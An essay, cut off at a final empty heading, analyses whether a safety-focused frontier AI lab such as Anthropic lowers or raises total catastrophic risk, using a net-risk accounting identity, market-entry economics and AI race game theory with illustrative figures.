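# Does a safety-focused AI lab lower or raise total risk? Replacement and net-risk tests

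## The test and its terms

A frontier lab is a company that trains frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Examples include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some people who think such systems could cause a catastrophe have founded or joined frontier labs for that reason, hoping that a careful developer at the front of the field will leave the world safer than it would otherwise be. A safety-motivated lab is a company that builds frontier AI and gives reducing AI risk as a main reason for existing. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is the clearest case.

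The net-risk test checks that hope by comparing the total catastrophic risk in a world with the lab to the total in a world without it. The lab fails if the risk is higher in the world with the lab. Catastrophic risk here means the probability of an AI-caused disaster on the scale of human extinction, permanent loss of human control or mass death.

A safety-motivated lab has a harder time than most companies defending a risky product by its benefits, because it shares much of its critics' view of the danger. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined the company in late 2025, wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he put the chance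 of this technology destroying humanity's future in double digits. He did not think medical and economic benefits justify building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) on present knowledge. The only viable justifications he saw rest on the possibility that someone else will build it anyway.

That defence is counterfactual because it depends on what would have happened if the lab had not existed or had not acted. Not everyone at Anthropic relies on it as heavily as Carlsmith does. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also counts the benefits of AI as a reason to build it. The net-risk test leaves out those benefits, so someone who greatly values faster cures could accept a lab that fails the test.

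### How Anthropic has argued for its existence

Anthropic's early case was largely about research. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that safety researchers need access to frontier models and control over them. Some dangers might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers have to see how a method's results change as models grow. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, showing this will require evidence from large models. Access through another company's public interface would not be enough, because researchers need the model itself to study its inner workings or retrain it.

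Anthropic acknowledged that safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and wrote that it must "make every effort to avoid" this. It also wrote that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers stuck with systems far behind the frontier. At the time, it leaned towards restraint and generally did not publish its capabilities research (work that makes models better at tasks in general), because it did not want to advance the field. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began to deploy it only when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

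The research case would hold even if every other lab were equally careful, provided that Anthropic learned things that others would not and passed them on. The replacement argument depends on rivals being less careful. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape its models' values, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the company's position as a "calculated bet". They write that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave that ground to developers who care less about safety. The argument depends mostly on whether powerful AI is coming regardless. They also grant that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, so they are defending a second-best choice.

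Another argument is that the lab can influence the rest of the industry, and this dominates the most recent statement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that the founding idea of Anthropic was that it could "reduce the overall risk from AI" compared with a world in which it did not exist. Rivals could adopt its published safety techniques. Its responsible practices would attract talented people, and other companies would have to match them. Its public analyses of risk would help society oversee the industry. Amodei calls this the race to the top. For example, he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

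His case rests more on changing how rivals behave than on beating them, since he says he does not mean a rush to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. The race to the top works better from the lead, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

The critic Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that it draws others into both races. This is a bad trade if the safety standard at the "top" is still far too low, as he thinks it is. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can also push rivals to raise their standards, though less strongly. If so, a lab is justified in taking the lead only if the influence it gains beyond what it would have in second place outweighs the extra acceleration.

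### Two conditions, and two readings of one of them

The defence of a safety-focused lab has to meet two conditions. Under the replacement condition, the lab must be safer than whoever would otherwise hold its position. Under the acceleration condition, the lab's presence must not raise total risk by making dangerous AI arrive sooner.

The answer depends largely on who would replace the lab. In the constitution, the replacement is a developer "less focused on safety". Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published two months before the essay above, that not building the technology deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". If all the labs in democratic countries stopped, an authoritarian state might well take their place, but if only one American lab stopped, its customers, chips and staff would more likely go to other American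 labs. A defence of a single company therefore has to compare it with those labs, and the safety gap may be much smaller than with an authoritarian state.

The acceleration condition has a strict reading and a net reading. Under the strict reading, the lab must add no risk through acceleration, whatever good it does elsewhere, while under the net reading it may add some if its safety gains are at least as large. The 2023 wording about making "every effort to avoid" acceleration comes close to the strict reading, although Anthropic was already weighing that effort against the disadvantages of falling behind. Amodei's 2026 argument clearly uses the net reading, as does Carlsmith's. Carlsmith thinks the good a company like Anthropic can do currently outweighs its part in shortening timelines and worsening the race, though he says he is less sure of this than he would like to be.

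Almost any competent lab speeds the field up a little, so under the strict reading a lab would fail even if it halved total risk and sped the field up by only a week. The net reading is much easier to abuse, because the acceleration happens now, while the safety gains that are supposed to offset it often lie in the future and nobody can check them yet.

### The accounting identity

One line of arithmetic holds the whole dispute:

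ΔR = p(r_L − r_C) + k·m + D − S

ΔR is the change in total catastrophic risk that the lab causes, and the net-risk test is that ΔR must not be above zero.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | the chance that the lab builds the decisive system, the one AI system whose safety or failure settles the outcome for everyone |
| r_L | the risk of catastrophe if the lab builds that system |
| r_C | the risk if the lab's replacement builds it |
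| m | the months by which the lab makes dangerous AI arrive sooner |
| k | the risk that each lost month adds |
| D | the risk added when rivals cut corners because of the lab |
| S | the risk removed when rivals become safer because of the lab |

If the lab does not change when the decisive system arrives, there are two cases. With probability p, the lab builds the system, and a risk of r_L replaces a risk of r_C. With probability 1 − p, a rival builds it whether or not the lab exists, but the lab may have changed how that rival behaves, for the worse (D) or for the better (S). D and S arise only in this second case, so they already include the factor 1 − p. If the lab brings the arrival date forward by m months, and each month adds k to the risk, the added risk is k·m.

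The term m includes only the months by which the lab itself makes dangerous AI arrive sooner. Suppose its research and products would bring dangerous AI forward by ten months if nobody else could have supplied them, but others would have supplied 70% of that progress. The replacement share, ρ, is then 0.7, and m is three months.

In an example with invented numbers, p is 0.25, r_L is 10% and r_C is 14%. The lab's safety margin, r_C − r_L, is four percentage points, so the first term is −1 point. If m is three months and k is 0.2 points a month, the delay adds 0.6 points. With D at 0.5 and S at 0.3, ΔR is −0.2 points, so the lab passes on the net reading but fails on the strict one. If the safety margin were three points instead of four, ΔR would be +0.05 points and the lab would fail on both.

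Because p multiplies only the safety margin, a lab that is unlikely to build the decisive system gets little credit for being careful. It breaks even when the margin equals (k·m + D − S)/p, which is 3.2 points in the example and would be 8 if p were 0.1 and the rest unchanged. A lab with a small p therefore has to justify itself mainly through S, as in Amodei's argument. In principle, a lab no safer than its replacement could pass on S alone.

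The size of the margin also depends on how hard the safety problem is. Anthropic set out three cases in 2023. If the problem is easy, catastrophe is unlikely whoever builds the system, so r_L and r_C are both small, and so is the gap between them. If it is hard but solvable, a careful builder may do much better than a careless one. If it is close to unsolvable, both risks are high and building carefully hardly helps. In that case, the company saw its role as gathering evidence of the danger and warning others, which falls under S in the identity. The replacement argument is therefore strongest in the middle case.

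D and k·m should not count the same harm twice. If a rival answers the lab's new model by cutting six weeks of testing from its own, the rival's model arrives six weeks earlier and less well tested. An analyst who sets k by asking how much worse things are when AI comes a month sooner may already be including the lost testing, and would then count it again under D. To avoid this, k should cover what everybody loses when AI arrives sooner (time for research, for laws, for building defences), assuming each developer's care stays the same, and D should cover the drop in care.

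A similar mistake is possible with r_C, which should describe the replacement in a world that never had the lab. Today's rivals may already use the lab's published methods, so an analyst who estimates r_C from them may understate the safety margin.

The test measures marginal risk, the risk a developer adds to what others already impose, so a lab can have a negative ΔR and still be unsafe. In the example, the lab's own system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, which hardly anyone would accept from a power station or an airline.

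### Three questions, each with its own baseline

People who argue over whether Anthropic is "net positive" are often answering different questions. They may be asking whether it was right to found it, whether it should continue now, or whether it should take a further step, such as training a larger model. The identity applies to all three questions, but "without the lab" means something different in each, so the numbers differ.

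The baseline for the founding is a world in which the founders did something else, such as staying with their previous employers or working on safety at a university or non-profit. m includes every month of acceleration since the founding, and S includes every safety practice that rivals copied. Anyone applying the test also has to decide whether to judge the founding by what the founders could have known at the time or by what has happened since.

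Whether the company should continue depends on where its resources would go if it closed, since closing would not give back the months by which it has already sped up AI development. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts those resources at about $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. The company may therefore be right to continue even if its founding failed the test, and if the founding was justified, continuing could still become wrong later.

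Picturing the world without Anthropic is also harder than it seems. Carlsmith says he feels worse about the present landscape when he imagines it without the company, but he adds that one must try to imagine what all its staff would be doing instead. He notes that the concentration of so many safety-minded people in one firm is an argument that the firm might be doing harm, and a reason why imagining the world with the firm simply removed can mislead. Anthropic could also leave the race without ceasing to exist. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when it should drop out on its own and turn to advocacy, or to alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) that it gives away. It would then keep part of its S while its p fell to zero.

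For a single further step, the baseline is the same lab without that step. Anthropic's decisions to hold Claude back in 2022 and to delay a training run in 2026 were steps of this kind. The forum post *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative* applies the question to one model. Its author thought the release was unlikely to make OpenAI bring out its next model sooner, but might lead OpenAI to invest less in alignment than it would have with a larger lead. On this view, m in the identity was about zero and D might have been positive.

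A lab could pass the test at every step, taking the state of the race as given each time, and still fail it over its whole history. Each release may look harmless because rivals are already close behind, but they may be close behind partly because of the lab's earlier releases.

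## Market theory on whether a new lab takes a place or adds one

How much of a lab's work others would have done anyway depends on what limits the number of frontier labs. In the fixed-slot model, outside limits set that number, so a new lab takes a place that another lab would have filled. In the additive model, a new lab adds to the number without displacing another. People who defend Anthropic by saying that somebody else would have been there assume the fixed-slot model, while critics who say that it turned a two-company race into a three-company race assume the additive model.

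The replacement lab also differs between the two models. With fixed slots, r_C in the accounting identity is the risk from whichever lab just missed a place, perhaps xAI or Meta. In the additive model, no lab misses a place, so without Anthropic one of the incumbents would build the decisive system that Anthropic might have built. r_C is then the average risk from OpenAI, Google and the other incumbents, weighted by each one's chance of building that system. A lab could be much safer than xAI but only slightly safer than Google DeepMind, so the choice of model can change the safety margin as well as the acceleration.

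### What could hold the number down

A frontier lab needs advanced chips, electricity, capital and researchers who know how to train very large models. If the supply of any of these were fixed and the existing labs already used all of it, a new lab could grow only by taking some from them.

Chips have not been that scarce so far. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had 20% to 30%, and the labs inside Google and Meta had roughly another 15%. The rest ran smaller companies' models, recommendation systems for social media and much else. A new lab could therefore get chips by outbidding those users, without taking any from another frontier lab.

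The room for additional labs is shrinking, so a model with a fixed number of places fits 2026 better than 2021. The price of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30% in 2026, and Epoch AI names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes. In Epoch's illustration, the two companies start with 20% of the world's computing power and grow a third faster than the total each year, which would give them about 80% within five years. Electricity and money are also getting scarcer. The power capacity of OpenAI's data centres rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output.

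Sunk costs, like scarcity, can limit the number of firms in an industry. These are costs that a firm pays before it sells anything and cannot get back. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, first published in 1991, the economist John Sutton (2007) used them to explain why some industries stay in a few hands even when their markets become enormous, and tested his explanation on twenty food and drink markets in six countries. In some industries, technology sets these costs, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory, and a bigger market has room for more factories and more owners. In others, firms choose how much to spend, because more advertising or research makes customers willing to pay more. Sutton calls such costs endogenous. As the market grows, so does the reward for outspending everyone else, and firms must spend more to be serious contenders.

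Ellickson (2000), in *Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry*, states the theorem behind this. Let M be total sales in the market and F the budget of the firm that sinks the most. Suppose that a firm spending x times as much as any rival would earn at least a fraction δ of M, before paying for that spending. An entrant could then spend xF and earn at least δM. In a settled market nobody finds this worth doing, so xF must be at least δM, and F at least δM/x. The biggest spender has to recover F from its own sales, so its market share is at least δ/x, however large the market is. With invented numbers, if doubling the top budget would win 40% of the market, the biggest spender always has at least 20%. It sinks at least $20 billion when the market is worth $100 billion and $200 billion when it is worth $1 trillion.

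Ellickson found this pattern in American supermarkets, which compete on store size and range. As cities grew, the lowest combined market share of the four largest chains levelled off above 30%. Among small grocery shops, which compete mostly on location, the equivalent share fell below 10%.

Frontier AI seems to fit the theory well. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted in Willison (2026), says that labs recoup much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up and margins fall. A lab that cannot afford the top budget misses most of those months.

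But the theorem sets a minimum share for the largest firm and does not fix the number of firms. A minimum of 20% is consistent with a monopoly, five equal firms, or one large firm with a dozen small ones. Sutton's theory can therefore explain why the world has a handful of frontier labs instead of fifty, but it cannot show that a third lab displaces another that would otherwise have been third.

Copying lowers the minimum level of concentration in Sutton's model. *Managing Spillovers* (Senyuta and Žigić, 2012) adds copying to the model by letting each firm receive, for free, a fraction of the improvements its rivals pay for. In the paper's worked example, an infinitely large market has room for about 2.6 firms if nobody copies and about four if the fraction is a quarter. Once the fraction reaches a half, the number of firms has no limit. But if firms can pay to protect their work, they may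 do so, and the market then becomes concentrated again.

Economists who study AI disagree along similar lines. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, saw a strong tendency towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several, because training a model is expensive and each further use is cheap. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, answer that matching the best model six months later costs a fraction of what the leader paid. They count only three firms at the frontier, or three and a half with xAI. A larger group of followers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, publish models that would have been at the frontier six months earlier.

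A follower six months behind may be a less ready replacement for a leading lab than that gap suggests, because some of its speed comes from copying and it might be slower without one of the labs it copies. Labs also can't fully prevent copying. According to Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议* (2026), xAI spent months training its coding models on Claude's output, and its engineers found other routes after Anthropic cut off their access.

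### Business stealing and the replacement share

Economists have studied for decades how a new firm can partly displace existing ones. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, examined what happens when a firm pays a set-up cost to join a market with few competitors. They call it business stealing when each existing firm sells less as a result, because the entrant has taken some of its sales from them. Total output may still rise, but by less than the entrant produces.

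The replacement share, ρ, can come straight out of their model. With N firms each producing q, total output is Nq. One more firm adds its own q, while the others together cut back by N times the fall in q. The share of the entrant's output that merely replaces theirs is

ρ = −(N/q)·(dq/dN)

where dq/dN is the change in each firm's output as the number of firms rises. If the others do not react, ρ is 0, which is the additive model. If the firms act as a cartel that holds total output constant, another of the cases in the paper, ρ is 1 and the entrant only divides the same output among more producers. The fixed-slot model has the same result by a different route, since there an outside limit holds the total down.

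In a standard example with a straight demand line, where firms independently choose how much to produce, ρ = N/(N + 1) for a firm that joins N incumbents. When a third firm joins two, each incumbent's output falls from a third to a quarter of what buyers would buy if the price equaled cost, and total output rises from two-thirds to three-quarters. The entrant produces a quarter but adds only a twelfth to the total, so ρ is two-thirds. For a fifth firm joining four, ρ would be 0.8. On this logic, each successive lab adds less to the total, and an early entrant such as Anthropic adds more than a late one.

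Under this model, a lab's commercial success is a poor measure of how much it has sped up the field. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, but some of those customers would otherwise have paid OpenAI or Google. *Up the Stack*, an essay on competition among AI companies, describes low switching costs and fairly interchangeable models, which should make business stealing strong. But Mankiw and Whinston point out that an entrant offering something different creates value that nobody else was supplying. A lab that opens up a new use for AI therefore has a lower ρ than one that sells a slightly better chatbot.

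Their model is about sales, and AI progress behaves differently. A rival that loses customers has less money for research, which pushes ρ up. But it may also spend more on research to win them back, in which case ρ is below zero and the entrant brings forward more progress than it makes itself. Ellickson found a similar reaction among supermarkets, where large rivals nearby led a chain to build larger stores. A value between 0 and 1 therefore assumes that rivals do not speed up in response.

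Nobody has measured ρ for AI labs the way economists have measured business stealing in other industries. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* compared 135 American cities with different numbers of stations to estimate how much of a new station's audience came from existing stations. Frontier AI has close to a single world market, so researchers have no similar market without Anthropic to compare it with.

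### Chips move more easily than teams

A single ρ hides large differences between inputs. Suppose that half of a lab's contribution to progress comes from its chips, a fifth from its capital and the rest from its founding team and their ideas. If others would have supplied 95% of the chips' contribution, 80% of the capital's and 30% of the team's, the overall ρ is about 0.73. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the team's percentage, which is the hardest to know.

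A recent deal provides a test for chips. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built a giant data centre in Memphis called Colossus 1 and merged with his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with mismatched chips and with delays in linking the data centre to its other sites. Anthropic was so short of capacity at the time that it counted peak-hour use more heavily against its subscribers' limits (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*). In May, Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1 for $1.25 billion a month.

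Google soon followed, signing up for about 110,000 chips at $920 million a month, according to Huxiu. Reflection AI, a much younger company, also took capacity at $150 million a month, according to Clubic's *SpaceX : l’IA « Colossus » au cœur d’un data center géant* (2026). *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by late November SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google.

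Within months, rivals were thus using chips that one frontier lab could not use well. Since the rivals could use them better, the move may have sped the field up, which would make ρ for those chips greater than 1. Reflection's contract also counts against a strict fixed-slot model, because it shows that a new company with enough money can rent what it needs. This case is a limited test of what happens when a lab closes, because xAI was lending out only part of its stock. It still planned a large expansion of its second site, and Musk called the arrangement with Anthropic short-term.

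Staff also move, but what they could do as a team may be lost when they leave. Huxiu reported that eight of xAI's co-founders had left by May 2026 and that its pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training, had shrunk from more than twenty people to fewer than five in a year. Tens of billions of dollars' worth of hardware did not make up for these losses. If a few dozen people matter this much, the additive model is strongest for a founding team whose members would otherwise have left frontier work.

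### The record of entry and exit

When OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI and Google led the work on large language models. Google's parent company then had two separate labs, Google Brain and DeepMind. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. By the spring of 2026, according to Goldstein and Salib, the leading developers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. The number of leading companies had risen from two to three or four, but the number of labs had barely changed because Google merged its two in 2023. That merger pooled their chips and staff, so the nearly constant number of labs is weak evidence that Anthropic displaced anyone.

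| Developer | Founded | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Reached the frontier and stayed there |
| Inflection AI | 2022 | Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024 |
| xAI | 2023 | Came close to the front, then lost staff and rented chips to rivals |
| DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (China) | 2023 | Became close followers with models that anyone can download |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Had released no model by the end of 2025 |
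| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | Had released a tool for customising models, but no frontier model, by the end of 2025 |

The number of competing labs has both fallen and risen. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* describes a period in which only five "finalists" remained: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The others had dropped out because of the cost. A year later, a new group had appeared, including Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek, which claimed that talent mattered more than the number of chips. Neither Safe Superintelligence nor Thinking Machines had joined the leading labs by the end of 2025.

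Many companies have tried and few have lasted, which fits the fixed-slot model and is what Sutton's theory would predict. Inflection may have failed partly because Anthropic was already competing for the same researchers and investors. But the fixed-slot model also implies that, without Anthropic, one of these companies would have become an equally strong third lab, and their record gives little support for that. Inflection gave up within two years of its founding, and xAI fell back despite having more computing power than most countries. OpenAI and Google kept growing, so if Anthropic took a place from anyone, it was not from a company already at the front. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

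In the additive model, an entrant also brings in new money and shows other investors that entry is possible. Anthropic's first funding round, $124 million in 2021, was led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI safety. He and other donors with the same concern would probably not have put that money into an ordinary AI start-up. Amazon's later billions are less clearly new money, since Amazon wanted a strong AI partner and could have backed another company. Amazon has since signed a large computing deal with OpenAI too, so the number of rich sponsors does not determine the number of labs either.

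Some critics say that xAI and Inflection started only because Anthropic's break with OpenAI had intensified the race. The usual reply is that the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, would have led them to start anyway. The dates mostly support this reply, since xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot all started in 2023. The exception is Inflection, which started in early 2022, when Anthropic was the best-known example of a small group leaving a large lab to build its own models.

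Anthropic's cloud computing bill was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, but Epoch AI reports that it was due to double in a single quarter of 2026, to about $6 billion. The market for chips is so tight that other AI companies would quickly rent most of the ones Anthropic gave up. Its ρ is therefore probably higher for the decision to continue than it was for the founding, and closing now would delay AI development less than never starting would have.

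### What the founders would have done instead

The estimate for the founding depends most on the founders. They included people who had led OpenAI's work on GPT-3 and on scaling laws, the regular patterns in how models improve as they grow. If they had gone to a university or a think tank, the field would have lost much of their work on capabilities, and ρ for the team would have been low.

If the founders had stayed at OpenAI, they would have done much the same work there. Raising the team's figure in the earlier example from 0.3 to 0.9 lifts the overall ρ from 0.73 to about 0.91. A ten-month contribution then adds about one month of acceleration instead of almost three. In that case, founding the lab sped up the field mainly through the money it attracted and the competition it created, and only slightly through the founders' own research.

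Anthropic's founders would also have changed OpenAI by staying. The company in Anthropic's place would have been an OpenAI that still employed them, and perhaps many of the safety-minded researchers who later joined them. It might have been more careful than the real OpenAI, which would shrink the safety margin. Or the founders might have lost the internal arguments, as people who leave a company over its direction often expect to. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati have since left OpenAI and started Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, respectively. A split may have been likely anyway, but those labs came three and four years after Anthropic, and a lab that started in 2024 would have had far less time to reach the frontier before chips became scarce.

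### Whether one lab fewer makes the rest easier to restrain

One argument against Anthropic does not depend on ρ. A race ends only when every serious competitor has stopped, accepted limits or dropped out, so removing one company leaves fewer that still have to do so. People who make this argument object that the usual defence imagines Anthropic gone and everything else continuing unchanged for ever, when its removal could be the first of several steps. Two companies can also negotiate and check an agreement more easily than three, regardless of how an extra competitor affects each one's caution.

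The reply is that the remaining companies would absorb its staff, chips and customers. Two companies, each 50% larger, may be no easier to stop than three, and they would have more money for lobbying. Competitors in China would also remain.

The Colossus episode supports the reply in cases where a lab shrinks or closes by itself, because the number of strong competitors fell but the chips kept running. It is weaker evidence about cases where a government shuts a lab and keeps its chips out of use, because others can then absorb only the lab's people. The form of restraint also matters, since rules that limit total computing power work about equally well with two labs or three, while a voluntary pause depends on how many chief executives have to agree.

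Which lab leaves also matters. The argument about the number of labs applies equally to removing OpenAI or Google, so it gives no reason to remove Anthropic first. If Anthropic is the company most willing to accept limits, an agreement between the other two could be harder to reach than one among all three.

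## Game theory on adding a competitor to a risky race

A new lab can make other labs less careful, however safe its own systems are. Several game theorists have modelled this effect, which is D in the accounting identity. They mostly assume that a new lab is an extra competitor, as in the additive model.

### The basic race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. The model makes the strong assumption that the risk of disaster depends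 only on the winner's s.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Between companies, enmity could just mean that the winner takes most of the money.

The maximum µ determines how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. A team gains one point by dropping all its precautions. If µ is 4, the most able team possible is four points ahead of the least able, so dropping precautions seldom decides the race. If µ is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats any completely safe one.

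Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its choice alone, all teams choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth s·e to it, because its AI works with probability s and it then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

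s = µ/(en)

so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With more teams, each is less careful, because its own carelessness hurts it only when it wins, and it wins less often.

If teams know their own capability but not their rivals', weaker teams take more risk. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. It chooses s = Δ/e, up to 1, which is just low enough that the runner-up has no reason to try to catch up. Having more teams makes a narrow lead more likely.

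With enmity at 0.5, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What teams know | µ | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 1 | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| Nothing | 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 4 | 4.7% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's capability | 4 | 12% | 17% | 27% |

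A third team usually raises the risk, but there are two exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and ability matters a lot (µ is high), only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents. At this level of enmity, a third team lowers the risk once µ is above about 2.7. With enmity at 1, µ has to be above about 5.1. A third team also adds no risk when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own, and µ is so high that all three choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues write that extra teams strictly increase the danger in this no-information case, but by their formula the risk stays at zero as long as µ is at least en, the enmity multiplied by the number of teams.

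Frontier labs can try each other's released models, so they are probably closest to the case of public capabilities, in which another team always adds risk. The fit is imperfect because labs keep their newest models private for a while.

### An entrant that is always careful

All the teams in this model cut their precautions when it pays. A safety-motivated lab is supposed not to, and it is easy to change the model to include one. Take two ordinary teams that know nothing about capabilities, and add a third that keeps s at 1 whatever the others do. Its caution is a handicap, so it wins less than a third of the time. The ordinary teams adjust their own safety to the new competition, from s to s′. If the careful team wins with probability q, the risk changes by

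ΔR = −q(1 − s) + (1 − q)(s − s′)

The first part is the benefit when the careful team wins, because a perfectly safe system replaces one with a risk of 1 − s. The second part is D, the harm when an ordinary team wins after taking less care than it would have taken without the entrant. Solving the altered model for three different races gives:

| Race | Two ordinary teams | With an ordinary third team | With a careful third team | Careful team's chance of winning |
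|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 31% | 15% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.75 | 25% | 50% | 24% | 9% |
| e = 1, µ = 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 75% | 0% |

In the top race, the careful team raises the total risk of disaster, although it would never cause one itself. Its wins remove 3.7 percentage points of risk, but the ordinary teams lower their safety from 0.75 to 0.64, which adds 9.4 points.

With enmity at 0.5, the ordinary teams reduce their safety only slightly, to 0.74. They are certain to get half the full payoff if the careful team wins, so they have little reason to take more risk to beat it. Total risk falls by about one percentage point. This benefit depends on the careful team's system being perfectly safe. If that system had a 10% risk of disaster, total risk would rise to 27%.

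In the bottom race, precautions slow the careful team so much that it can never win. The other teams know this and ignore the careful team, so adding it doesn't change the risk. A real lab in that position could still raise the risk, because rivals may overestimate its chances or rush their releases to keep customers from switching to it.

In all three races, risk is much lower with a careful third team than with an ordinary one. In the top race, risk falls from 50% to 31% if the careful team replaces an ordinary team, but rises from 25% to 31% if it joins a race that would otherwise have had only two teams. The same lab therefore passes the net-risk test in the fixed-slot model and fails it in the additive model.

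### When one lab holds back

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a similar pattern in a far more detailed model. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, and a lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. The danger grows with capability and the pace of progress, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. In Gan's main scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five.

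If one of the three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk is 57%. That is much lower than when all three race, but four points higher than with two labs alone, a difference too small to rely on. Gan assumes that each lab carries an equal share of the industry's danger, so each takes half of it into account when there are two labs and only a third when there are three. This alone makes two labs slower than three. In a version where each lab adds a fixed amount of danger, total risk still rises with the number of labs in the cases Gan calculated.

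In Gan's model, labs keep their safety spending fixed and change only their speed, so if a new lab makes them faster, some of the harm belongs under m rather than D.

When one lab holds back a little, its rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize. With three labs, the rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main scenario, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount.

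Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. But competitors should slow down if one company can convincingly commit to moving carefully, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work. A government project that puts safety first could have the same effect. This supports the idea of a safety-focused lab more than any of the results above, but it depends on rivals believing that the lab would accept falling behind. A company that needs revenue to pay for its next model will find it harder to convince them of that than a government project, which can do without customers.

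These models can show the direction of an effect under stated assumptions and which assumption would reverse it, but not how large D is for OpenAI or Google. Gan took the 75% risk for three labs from another group's worked example and describes the inputs as a scenario rather than estimates. If arriving early improved a lab's chance of the prize only half as much, the risk with three labs would be 49%. Nobody has measured enmity or µ for AI companies, so the 31% and 24% in the altered Armstrong model are also illustrations.

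### Rivals that fall behind

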